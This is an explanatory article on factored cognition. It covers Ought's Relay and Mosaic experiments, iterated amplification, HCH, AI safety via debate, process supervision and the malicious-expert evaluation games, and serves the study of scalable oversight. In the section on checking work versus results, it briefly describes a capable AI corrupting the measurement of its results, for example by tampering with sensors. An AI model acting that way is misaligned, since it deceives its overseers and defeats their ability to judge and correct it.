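# Factored cognition experiments and whether open-ended research can be split into separately checked pieces

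## What factored cognition is and why people wanted it

Factored cognition means solving a hard thinking task by dividing it into small, mostly independent subtasks and giving them to people or AI models who do not see the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, made the idea its main project in 2018. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes the workers as "individual agents who don't know the big picture". AI safety researchers took an interest because several of their plans for supervising very capable AI systems work only if people can divide thinking in this way.

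### Subtasks, limits and trees

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) sketches a way to split up the question of whether iron supplements would do someone any good. The first steps are to settle what kind of iron and what benefit the person has in mind, then search for candidate papers. The next step is to ask whether each paper studied similar people, whether it reports a randomised trial and whether its risk of bias is tolerable. The last steps are to discard the papers that fail and summarise the rest.

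Each of these jobs is a subtask. A subtask is self-contained if a worker can solve it without knowing the larger task it serves. "Did this study assign its participants at random?" is self-contained, because someone who has the paper can answer it without knowing that anybody is thinking of buying iron tablets. "Is this study relevant?" is not, because relevance depends on a question the worker has never seen. Whoever splits the task can sometimes fix this by being more specific ("Did the study include women under forty with low iron?"), but that makes the question longer and takes more thought beforehand.

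A context limit caps the time a worker has (fifteen minutes is typical) or the amount of text a worker may read and write. Without a limit, a worker could read up on the entire problem and solve it the ordinary way. A decomposition tree is the resulting structure, with the original question at the top, its subquestions below it, and their subquestions below those. Workers answer each subquestion separately and pass the answers back up. Combining these into an answer to the original question is a separate task called integration.

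The total work in a tree like this grows quickly with each layer, even though no one in it thinks for more than fifteen minutes. Ought asks the reader to imagine having fifteen minutes for a question, plus a hundred very fast copies of themselves who also have fifteen minutes each. One layer of copies supplies about 25 hours of work. If every copy has a hundred copies of its own, the total is about 2,500 hours, and a third layer brings it to roughly 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work.

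Ordinary division of labour is similar but lacks this restriction. An engineer who designs the battery of an electric car knows that the product is a car, can talk to the people building the motor, and may have ten years of experience with batteries. Crowdsourcing workers can usually see the overall goal too. A volunteer who fixes one paragraph of an online encyclopedia can read the rest of the article. Some crowdsourced work, such as labelling photographs one at a time, does hide its purpose, but an organiser has already divided the job into thousands of near-identical pieces. In factored cognition, the workers often have to decide for themselves how to split a question that nobody has split before.

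### Amplification, HCH and debate

To train an AI model, its developers need some signal of how well it is doing. The rules of Go provide one, and a person can provide one for labelling photographs. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), at OpenAI, wanted a signal for tasks where neither rules nor a person can provide it. Their example is comparing two designs for a city's transit system. No single person can weigh everything that matters, and data on how the system performs take ten years to arrive.

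Their proposal, iterated amplification, begins with a trusted human *H* of limited ability and a model *X* that at first answers at random. *H* receives a question, thinks of useful subquestions, sends each one to a copy of *X*, and uses their answers to compose an answer to the original question. The team of *H* and the copies is written $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. The developers train *X* to predict the team's answers. Early on the copies are useless, so *X* learns to answer only the easy questions that *H* can answer alone. *H* can then send easy subquestions to the copies and answer slightly harder questions, which *X* learns to answer in turn. The team stays a little ahead of the model throughout. If all goes well, the result is one fast model that approximates an exponentially large group of people.

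For the transit question, *H* might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits again into construction and maintenance, and the construction question splits into finding comparable projects and estimating how this one differs. The split does not have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if ten copies working together do only ten per cent better than one, the gain is a usable signal because training can build on it in the next round.

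They tried the method on five toy problems, including finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. The model learned almost as fast as it did from the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm that split the problems, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. So a model can learn from decompositions when somebody already knows how to decompose the problem. They wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", and Ought's experiments with human participants were meant to fill this gap. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

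Christiano had earlier named the ideal that this training approximates. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first posted in 2016), he imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who is consulting another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but it defines fairly precisely what a person would conclude with unlimited help from copies of themselves. Each Hugh must pass down something smaller than he received because, as one commenter observed, if every Hugh forwards the question unchanged, no work ever gets done.

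Another commenter asked how much a finite version could do, given a tree ten levels deep in which each person has one day and ten queries. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could pass along references to longer documents. He added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether an understanding that takes one person months to acquire can be spread across people who have a day each, rather than about the amount of labour, since such a tree contains about a billion person-days.

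Debate uses the tree differently. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the system that said the most true and useful things. Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. One system, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters thought decisive, not a list of everything relevant to holidays.

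A mathematical example shows why one line might be enough. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and Bob believes her figure is wrong. Alice must also state the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong and her halves add up to it, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats. After about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime. The judge can therefore decide a claim about a billion numbers with some addition and one easy check.

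A debate therefore follows a single path from the top of a decomposition tree to the bottom, while one step of amplification deals with a question and its immediate subquestions. Rafael Harth's *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out that in amplification the person has to find a good way to split the question, whereas in debate the AI systems find it and the person at most has to judge whether the split is valid. This moves the burden to Bob. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which is clearly true of the primes example because Bob can recount each half. In an ordinary argument, he may know that something is wrong but be unable to say where, a difficulty that arose in OpenAI's later debates between people.

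### A claim about capability

These schemes share an assumption, the factored cognition hypothesis. The hypothesis is roughly that one can break any question into easier subquestions whose answers settle the original, and keep breaking those down until a smart person can answer each one in perhaps fifteen minutes.

The hypothesis is about capability, meaning how much a tree of limited workers can get done, not about safety. A tree of dishonest workers would give dishonest answers even if the hypothesis were true. If it were false, a tree of honest workers might be perfectly safe but fail at the tasks people most want done, and developers would then have a strong incentive to train their systems some other way. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out that if questions no longer split into easier ones at just one level of difficulty, progress may stop at that level.

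Versions of the hypothesis differ greatly in strength. Christiano and colleagues need only assume that, at each stage of training, a person coordinating several copies of a model does better than one copy. Someone who hopes to match any other way of building AI needs a much stronger version. A tree of clerks following simple rules can, in principle, carry out any algorithm, but this doesn't help much because the hard part is finding the right algorithm when everyone looking for it has only a few minutes and a fragment of the problem.

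Christiano and colleagues support their assumption by noting that human organisations often far outperform individuals. This is decent evidence for the weak version but much less so for the strong one, because members of successful organisations share a great deal of context and build up expertise over years, and a context limit takes both away. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still describes which tasks can be usefully decomposed as an open question.

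### Checking the work or checking the result

People accepted these awkward restrictions because they worried about the alternative, a single AI system that pursues a goal over months or years and is trained according to how well things seem to turn out. Ought argues that a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement of its results than to do the job, for instance by tampering with sensors or with the institutions that read them. For many important tasks, no such measurement is available. Nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether a policy was wise before giving feedback on it. If people could split a long task into many short ones, they could check each piece of work when a worker handed it in.

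This is usually called process supervision, which means giving feedback on each step of the work according to whether that step was sensible. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. Ought uses the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trusting a process. Engineers expected it to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold.

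The best-known comparisons of process and outcome feedback come from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained models to score solutions to maths problems and had each scoring model choose the best of 500 attempts. Models trained with feedback on every step (process feedback) chose better than models trained with feedback on whole solutions (outcome feedback), whatever the amount of training data. Part of the reason is that checking only the final answer rewards solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) favour outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback mostly elsewhere. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) leaves open whether the success in mathematics carries over to medicine, law or biology, where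 steps are less distinct and errors more arguable. Written maths solutions also come already divided into steps, so these studies are evidence that checking steps helps once the steps exist, but they are little evidence about whether an arbitrary problem can be divided into steps.

Process supervision competes with tuning all the parts of a system together, which is hard to resist because it nearly always improves the overall score, even when the designer starts with meaningful parts. Computer vision and language processing both went this way. Ought concedes that after such tuning nobody can interpret the parts separately. Iterated amplification has a related weakness, since the developers discard the tree after training. Christiano and colleagues expect that the finished model will generally not follow the steps of the tree whose answers it learned, and may treat a problem as a whole. The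 checks then cover the answers it learned from but not its own reasoning, which people can examine only by looking inside the model. Ought regarded such work as a complement to its own, since better decomposition reduces how much people have to rely on reading a model's internals.

### The case of interpretability

In an interpretability investigation, researchers try to find out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the usual steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, then test the hypotheses. A component is any such part, such as a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information from one position in a text to another. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such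 as working out which of two people a sentence should name next. In activation patching, the investigator runs the network on one prompt, replaces a single component's output with its output on a different prompt, and records how the final answer changes. Each patch is a short job that produces a number, so the work looks well suited to workers who never see the whole investigation. But Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, warn that a component's measured effect may change when another component changes, and that patching one place at a time generally cannot reveal this. Can people, or teams of AI agents, divide open-ended research of this kind into pieces that someone can check one at a time? If every piece passes, how far should anyone trust the combined explanation?

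## Splitting the work: the relay and question-tree experiments

Ought began with programming puzzles and exam questions, which have known answers and so are far easier to mark than research. By Ought's count, people spent about 100 hours on two experiments in the second half of 2018. Half of that time went into Relay, where players took turns at a single problem, and half into Mosaic, where they answered questions arranged in a decomposition tree. Both experiments split the work of producing an answer, which Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls factored generation and illustrates with a person who has to return a list of all the nouns in a sentence. A hundred hours is two and a half weeks of one person's working time, so the results are unlikely to settle much.

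### Ten minutes each

Relay ran from September to November 2018. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper, suggested the format, and Ben Goldhaber built the software and ran the games. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler ones asks for the number of ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. A solver needs a mathematical idea and working code, and the website automatically checks the final number.

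The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Every ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and code, until someone computed the correct answer. Goldhaber didn't tell the players how to divide the problem, because he wanted to see which strategies they would invent. They could all read the original problem, so the pieces they handed on did not have to be self-contained. But a hard problem might take ten minutes to read and understand, so the expectation was that players would set small jobs for later players that didn't require understanding the whole problem.

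Goldhaber and Owain Evans published a fuller account in July 2020, available through LessWrong's *Ought* page. They report 103 volunteers, 40 problems, 25 chains of more than five people, 48 hours of work and 4 problems solved. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) also reports 40 problems and 4 solved. Its other figures differ slightly, but not enough to matter. It lists 98 sign-ups, 281 attempts, 25 problems with at least five attempts and a total time of about 47 hours.

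The success rate of four out of 40 partly reflects how little work most problems received. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players, working alone, would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem. The 281 attempts averaged about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem. That is roughly as much time as a single person might have needed, but the organisers expected a relay to be substantially slower. Some chains presumably stopped because too few of the volunteer players came back to continue them.

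### What the players inherited

The individual chains are more informative than the total. On a problem called Prize Strings, each player quickly built on the previous player's work, and the third got the answer. Seven people worked on Empty Chairs, a problem that needs a lot of mathematics, and improved the solution step by step but didn't finish it.

A Scoop of Blancmange had 13 attempts and counts as unsolved, although the last answer was off by only one in the eighth decimal place. The task is to calculate, to eight decimal places, how much of the area under a crinkled curve lies inside a certain circle. The curve is made by adding together smaller and smaller zigzags. Brumme, in *Problem 226*, solves it by finding where the circle crosses the curve and numerically adding up the area between those two points. Anyone whose answer agrees to seven decimal places has almost certainly understood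 all of this and has only a rounding or precision error left. For factored cognition, this chain is closer to a success than a failure, but a yes-or-no check counts it as a failure.

The longest chain had 41 players and failed. At ten minutes a turn, they spent almost seven hours on one puzzle, Project Euler's *Step Numbers*, which asks how many pandigital step numbers there are below $10^{40}$. A step number is one whose neighbouring digits always differ by one, such as 45656, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. There are far too many candidates to test one by one, so a program has to build numbers digit by digit while tracking which digits have already appeared. The relay's code tracked them with a row of true-or-false flags, but one line wrongly set the flag for a number's first digit to false, and that line was still there when the last player finished.

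Goldhaber and Evans think the bug probably contributed to the failure, and that the program had become too large and complicated for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes. A small test might have exposed it. Only one pandigital step number has ten digits, 9876543210, and its only 9 comes first. If the code treated that 9 as missing, it would have counted zero such numbers below $10^{10}$ instead of one. A player could run this check without understanding the rest of the program, but someone had to think of it, and players with ten minutes and a half-finished program tend to extend it. Ought also noted that it is hard to be confident that earlier players haven't introduced bugs when those players are strangers.

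One participant later recalled that in a few games he spent his whole turn reading a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In another game, on a problem about prime numbers, someone had worked out that the solution would need a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The participant could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the full problem. The subtask was self-contained because it had a precise specification, anybody could check the result on a few known primes, and the rest of the program needed only the true-or-false answer. The same participant observed that finding a bug is often not self-contained, because it requires understanding both the problem and the code.

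The players invented ways of helping one another. They marked up their notes with square brackets and strikethroughs to show newcomers which parts to skip. On one problem, Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, several people spent their turns cleaning up the document and writing out the next steps. Ought singled out three habits that seemed to help: using part of a turn to plan and simplify for the next player, writing tests for the parts of a problem, and keeping a task list that separated jobs that were ready to do from those that were still too vague. It did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies work best. Goldhaber concluded that anyone designing a piece of work should first decide exactly what it will return to whoever asked for it, so that the worker knows what to do and the pieces are easier to combine.

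### The cost of catching up

Very short turns are inefficient because reading takes up much of each one. Suppose a job needs 45 minutes of useful work, and each person who takes it over must first spend 8 minutes reading the problem and the notes. A ten-minute turn leaves 2 minutes for useful work, so the job takes 23 turns. A thirty-minute turn leaves 22 minutes, so the job takes 3. If reading fills the whole turn, the job never gets finished, however many people take part.

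In symbols, a job with $W$ minutes of useful work, turns of $T$ minutes and $r$ minutes of reading per turn takes

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{W}{T - r} \right\rceil$$

turns, where the brackets mean rounding up, provided that $T$ is larger than $r$. The table applies this to the same imaginary job.

| Length of turn | Reading per turn | Useful minutes per turn | Turns needed | Total labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
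| 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 | 23 | 229 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 | 9 | 90 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 22 | 3 | 69 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 0 | never finishes | no limit |

Better notes help a great deal when turns are short. Cutting the reading time from 8 minutes to 5 saves 14 of the 23 turns, so it is worth using an entire turn to tidy the document.

Assuming a fixed reading time overestimates how much Relay players can get done, because each player leaves more for the next one to read. Suppose the first player needs 2 minutes to read the problem and each turn adds another minute of reading. The useful time per turn then falls from 8 minutes to 7, then 6, and eventually to 1, for a total of 36 minutes. The ninth player spends the whole turn reading. A job that needs 45 minutes of work will stay unfinished unless someone shortens the notes, even if the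 first few turns go well.

The other remedy is to give the next worker a task that doesn't depend on the notes. The person who wrote the primality test had very little to read, although the problem was as hard as ever. So $r$ depends mostly on how the previous workers divided the problem. To divide it well, someone has to understand it within the same ten minutes.

Experiments on chains of people in other fields found similar drawbacks. *Cumulative improvements in iterated problem solving* reports a game in which people had 25 minutes to discover tools, each starting from what the previous players had found. Participants consistently discovered more tools than their predecessors, but those who inherited more tools needed more time to recreate them. In that game, 25 minutes was enough time to recreate the inherited tools and discover new ones.

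Written explanations can also be unreliable. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes work by Maxime Derex and colleagues in which people took turns positioning weights on a simple physical device. The first participant in a chain understood the device only slightly better than chance, and the fifth understood it no better on average. Understanding still did not improve in a second version, where participants could write down why they had placed the weights as they did, because most of them wrote theories that were wrong or incomplete. A relay player who reads the notes carefully may therefore adopt earlier players' mistakes while building on their progress.

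People who stay with one project have to catch up only once. In *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019), programmers worked on microtasks limited to 15 minutes each. They took 24 minutes on average to submit their first, though the median time was about 4 minutes for writing and testing a piece of code and about 3 for a review. Of the 31.5 hours they worked, 21 went into submitted microtasks, and most of the rest went into learning the environment, a survey and skipped tasks. After the first half-hour they could reuse what they had learned because the next microtask resembled the last, whereas a Relay player who moved to another puzzle had to start again.

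### The missing comparison

Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They say "probably" because they didn't give the same problems to a matched group of programmers working alone. The solo time of 20 to 90 minutes is therefore an estimate, and most relay chains never finished, so they have no completion time to compare with it.

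The players also had little chance to improve. Doing well in Relay means making a small contribution that leaves the next person better placed, rather than following the natural instinct to push the solution as far as possible before time runs out. Ought found that people tended to need several attempts to get a feel for this. Its 98 users made 281 attempts, fewer than three each on average, and since a smaller group did much of the work, many volunteers must have stopped after one or two.

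Some of the volunteers also could not have solved these puzzles alone with unlimited time, which makes it hard to say whether a failure came from splitting the work or from the people doing it. When asked afterwards what the experiment had shown about factored cognition, Goldhaber said there wasn't much to conclude, because the problems, the mix of players and the software could each have been responsible. Ought then tried relays with small fixed teams, partly to reduce these difficulties, but Goldhaber and Evans later decided to pause the project.

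A comparison group would also have to separate the effect of stopping every ten minutes from the effect of handing over to someone else, since Relay combined them. The participant who came across the ten-page document said that playing felt a lot like returning to his own project after a break, when he had to work out again what he'd been doing if he hadn't left himself good notes. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, included a suitable control in an experiment on how people learn from one another. Some participants worked alone in repeated sessions for the same total time as the other conditions, and they outperformed everyone else. The equivalent for Relay would be one programmer working in ten-minute bursts on different days. If that person did nearly as badly as the relay, interruption would be the main problem. If they did much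 better, the main problem would be what people fail to pass on.

*Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020) describes a controlled comparison of 28 developers, some of whom received ordinary programming tasks while others received microtasks. Microtasks shortened the time people took to get started and, to the researcher's surprise, improved both code quality and individual developers' productivity. A later trial with the telecommunications company NTT used the method to implement and test an 8,000-line project.

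However, those developers had an advantage over the Relay players, because the system's designers had already decided how to divide the work and had built a check into each piece. Every microtask followed the same steps: identify one thing the program should do, write a test for it, then write code that passes the test. Relay players had to work out a division themselves, in ten minutes, for an unfamiliar problem. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that working on small pieces is much less of an obstacle than deciding what the pieces should be.

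### Ninety seconds per question

Mosaic was a web application designed so that, unlike in Relay, nobody would see everything. Each person opened a workspace containing a single question and could answer it or ask subquestions, which other people received in their own workspaces. They could also include pointers, which are references to longer text that the next reader could open or ignore.

By mid-2018, Ought had run only informal trials in which one person filled in an entire tree. That person remembered the top question while answering the ones at the bottom, so the trials revealed little about isolated workers. Ought then planned a test with about five people and a human manager to hand out the questions. Managing was harder than expected, so Ought replaced the manager with an automatic scheduler. The scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace, spread the effort evenly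 across the top-level questions, and made sure subquestions had answers before anyone went back to the question above them.

The seven sessions took place online in the last two months of the year, about one a week, and each lasted an hour. Each had 7 to 10 volunteers from OpenAI, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation) and similar places, all well informed and aware of the purpose of the exercise. In all but one session they worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, which ask about a short passage. All but the last session had time limits, generally 90 seconds for each workspace. The sessions took about 50 person-hours in total, some of which were used for discussing strategy.

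At an ordinary reading speed, a worker can read perhaps 350 words in ninety seconds, which may not cover the passage, let alone leave time to think and write. For a question about why an author mentions a lighthouse, one worker could find the sentence that mentions it, and another could summarise the paragraph before. But the author may have mentioned the lighthouse to undercut something said at the beginning. A worker who has seen neither the beginning nor the question has no reason to report this, so the person at the top receives two accurate answers that don't help.

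Ought reported that questions which take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours with factored cognition, about twelve times as long. If Ought meant hours on the clock, the total labour was even greater, because several people could work on one tree at once. Since each session lasted only an hour, the participants finished few of the questions they attempted. Ought believed they could have solved many of them, perhaps all, with more total time. No separate group answered the same questions alone, so the factor of twelve is a rough guide to the overhead, like the solo times in Relay.

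Some of the overhead came from people not knowing what others would do. Each workspace had a time budget, and a worker could pass part of it down with a subquestion. It wasn't clear whether someone who couldn't use the remaining time well should spend it anyway or return it. The participants proposed norms for such cases and collected them in a shared document, but by the end of the year they were not yet following them consistently. Early on, Ought also asked people to hold back, for example by not using all their time or opening too many pointers. It later dropped these requests and let participants do anything the software allowed. It also came to prefer a mostly fixed group whose members could get better at dividing questions.

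### From seconds to characters

Ought mainly wanted to change the kind of limit it used. A time limit forces people to split their work, but it also makes them frantic, and Ought suspected that the rush was making the problem harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting how much a worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters (about 70 words) each way.

Time limits and character limits test different things. When someone with 90 seconds fails, the result doesn't show whether they lacked information or had no time to think of a good subquestion. Someone who can read only 400 characters still can't take in the passage, but may spend ten minutes working out what to ask about it, so missing context is a much more likely explanation for failure than haste. The disadvantage of a character limit is that a patient worker can do a lot of reasoning in a single workspace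 without writing it down, so other people can't inspect all the thinking, which was part of the original appeal of short pieces.

It also doesn't make the tree smaller. To do that, Ought introduced oracles, people with an unlimited budget and full background information who answer chosen subquestions directly. Some branches could plainly be answered by further splitting, so the experimenter learns very little from watching participants spend half an hour on one. If the oracle answers those branches, the other participants can spend their hour on the parts where splitting might fail. In the lighthouse example, an oracle could summarize a paragraph and leave the participants to work out which paragraphs matter and how they bear on the question.

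In an experiment with oracles, however, a finished tree shows that people could solve the problem by splitting it, but only if they could also have solved every branch the oracle answered. The experimenters have to judge this beforehand, and they may be wrong. For instance, an oracle who has read the entire passage may put something into a summary that an isolated worker would have left out.

Ought ran these exploratory experiments to improve its methods, not to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Its tentative conclusion was that "factored cognition seems neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. But they had needed repeated work on this one kind of question to get that far, and Ought thought the sessions had probably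 not yet reached the hardest part of the problem. What the participants learned about breaking down exam passages may not help them much with unfamiliar questions.

After a few more experiments, Ought concluded that any interestingly complex task would need an extremely large tree if people had to produce the whole answer in pieces. Oracles could stand in for most of the tree, but someone had to choose which branches to leave for the participants. An adversary could choose them, and would win by finding a branch where splitting failed. With this setup, participants were close to checking an expert's answer instead of composing their own, and in March 2019 Ought switched to experiments in which people divided up the work of judging answers.

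## Splitting the checking: judges who see one step of an argument

Factored evaluation means splitting up the work of judging an answer that someone else produced. In the evaluation version of Ought's task about the nouns in a sentence, a person sees two candidate answers, "dog" and "cat", and only says which is better. When the answers are too long or too technical for one person to compare, that person asks smaller questions about them, which other people answer.

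Ought gave four reasons for switching in March 2019. One was that factored generation requires enormous trees. Another was that good answers often exist already. If a specialist, or an AI system trained in the ordinary way, can answer a question well, and somebody can tell whether the answer is good, there is little point in having hundreds of people reconstruct it in small pieces. Checking is also often easier than solving. A Sudoku may take an hour to fill in, but anyone can check a finished grid in a couple of minutes.

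The remaining reason is that an AI developer needs judgements of which summary is better, and can use them directly as a reward in training. People who write a summary together give the developer an example for a model to imitate. The model's own summary will nearly always differ from the example, and the example alone doesn't show whether the difference matters. Swapping two sentences may be harmless, but dropping the word "not" may ruin the summary.

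Sudoku is a favourable case because the grid contains everything a checker needs. Checking whether a summary is fair also requires knowing what it leaves out, which isn't in the summary. Judges in Ought's later experiment often failed for a similar reason.

### The music-review game

Ought's first version was a game about album reviews from Pitchfork, an online music magazine. The judge has to say what the reviewer thinks of the album but may read at most 650 characters of the review, about 110 words. Two experts, one honest and one malicious, have read the whole review, and each offers an answer. The malicious expert tries to make the judge accept a wrong answer that sounds plausible. The reading limit simulates cases where the experts know more than they could explain to the judge in any reasonable time.

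Suppose one expert answers that the reviewer admires the singing but finds the album too long, and the other answers that the reviewer considers it the singer's best work. The judge may ask up to six questions before choosing, and might first ask for the most critical remark about the album as a whole. Both experts reply, but one of them is still malicious, so the judge can't just trust a reply. The question starts a new game, in which a different judge decides which reply to believe and may ask further questions before choosing. The first judge then continues with the reply the second judge picked. No new game starts when a judge chooses without asking anything.

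Nobody may lie about a quotation or where it appears in the review. This rule prevents the experts from contradicting each other forever, because every dispute eventually comes down to what a few words of real text mean. A genuine quotation can still mislead. For example, "Her finest work in years" might refer to an earlier album. The honest expert then has to find another quotation that shows this and is short enough for the judge to read.

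The game is a more demanding test than Relay or the first Mosaic sessions because one participant wants it to fail. Ought hoped to show that judges consistently pick the honest answer even when the malicious expert is very strong. By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments, more than the previous year's two experiments had taken in total. Ought concluded at that point that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably for reading comprehension.

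The questions people asked were disappointing. Ought had assumed that if it set the rules and told people whether they had won, good strategies would emerge as more of them tried to win. Participants invented tactics, but many of these worked only for Pitchfork reviews under these rules, and Ought wanted methods for judging answers to open-ended questions. It concluded that inventing such methods takes a few people working on the problem for long stretches, preferably with a background in probability and logic, rather than many people who contribute occasionally.

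Some of the tactics looked promising, though Ought thought that none was sufficient on its own. Judges could split each answer into separate claims and ask the experts for evidence on each, or ask both experts which parts of each answer were most likely to mislead. Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested always asking the experts what procedure to use for choosing between the answers, and then following it. This lets people who have read the review decide how to divide the question, but the malicious expert proposes a procedure too, so the judges then have to choose between procedures. The experts could also set out a complete argument for each answer at the start, in a standard format, which judges could then check piece by piece.

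Judges also made avoidable mistakes. Even skilled ones sometimes misread a question or passage and picked the wrong answer. In nested games such a mistake can spread, because the judge above receives the wrong answer as if it had won fairly. Ought's remedy was ensembling, which means giving the same subtask to several people and combining their answers, for instance by a vote.

Ensembling multiplies the work, however, and the trees were already too large. One ran for more than two months without producing a top-level answer. In that time, 22 people worked on 195 assignments and the judges asked 42 subquestions. Under these rules, a tree can reach 42 subquestions in two layers, if the first judge asks six and the judges of those six ask six each ($6 + 36 = 42$). Another full layer would add 216.

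Ought introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch so that games would finish. The two experts agree to follow one path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. The game then resembles the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, which follow a single line of argument. The drawback is that the honest expert has to recognise the one branch that will expose the wrong answer. Ought also decided to devise strategies itself and to test them on much smaller trees.

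### Film reviews as trees of claims

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues, January 2020) reported such a test. It replaced the back-and-forth questioning with a complete argument that experts wrote beforehand. An expert read a film review from Roger Ebert's collection and wrote a claim about it whose truth or falsehood seemed at least 90% certain, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The same expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and quotations from the review. A second expert added rebuttals, which could only be further quotations from it.

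The result is a claim tree. At depth 0 it contains only the main claim. At depth 1 it adds quotations for and against the claim. At depth 2 the main claim rests on several subclaims, and each subclaim rests on quotations. Each judge sees only one step of the tree, whereas a judge in a debate usually reads the entire exchange. Some judges read the main claim and the subclaims and estimate how likely the main claim is if all the subclaims are true. Others read one subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely that subclaim is.

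Saunders and colleagues combined the steps with a weakest-link rule, which rejects the main claim if the judges find any step in its tree unlikely.

They built trees for 51 reviews, each in three versions, and for 49 of the reviews every step received at least four judgements. The judges made 2,722 judgements, of which 826 were on bare claims, 344 on depth-1 trees and 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees, which had about four steps each. According to the experts, 24 of the 49 main claims were true and 25 were false.

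The experimenters had to choose two numbers to turn several people's percentages into a pass or a fail. The first is a percentile, which reduces the percentages to a single figure. If four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the median is 25%, while the 25th percentile, which gives more weight to the doubters, is 17.5%. The second is the threshold that this figure has to exceed. Saunders and colleagues chose both numbers after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that are accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims sorted correctly.

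| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The counts add up to 51 trees at each of depths 0 and 1 but 49 at depth 2, so the columns don't cover exactly the same claims. This makes little difference to the percentages. Choosing the settings afterwards matters more, as the depth-0 column shows. The judges at that depth had no evidence. Their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose true or false, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims. Yet the search for good settings found one with perfect precision and 55% accuracy, compared with 51% accuracy for rejecting every claim.

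The 91% precision at depth 2 is also uncertain, because only 11 claims were accepted, 10 of them true. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 98%, and that doesn't account for the choice of settings.

Judges who saw evidence did better than judges who saw none, which is reassuring but doesn't test factored cognition. A depth-1 tree has only one step, so each judge sees the complete argument. Testing whether dividing the argument helps requires comparing depth 2 with depth 1. At depth 2, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim, but Saunders and colleagues say that their results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. Depth 2 was not clearly better even though its judges of main claims had the advantage of more text, with up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, compared with 200 of each at depth 1.

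### The arithmetic of the weakest link

The weakest-link rule protects against false claims, but it is hard on true ones. Suppose that a sound argument has four steps and that judges pass each sound step with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The whole argument passes with probability

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41,$$

so the rule rejects most sound arguments even though the judges are right about four steps in five.

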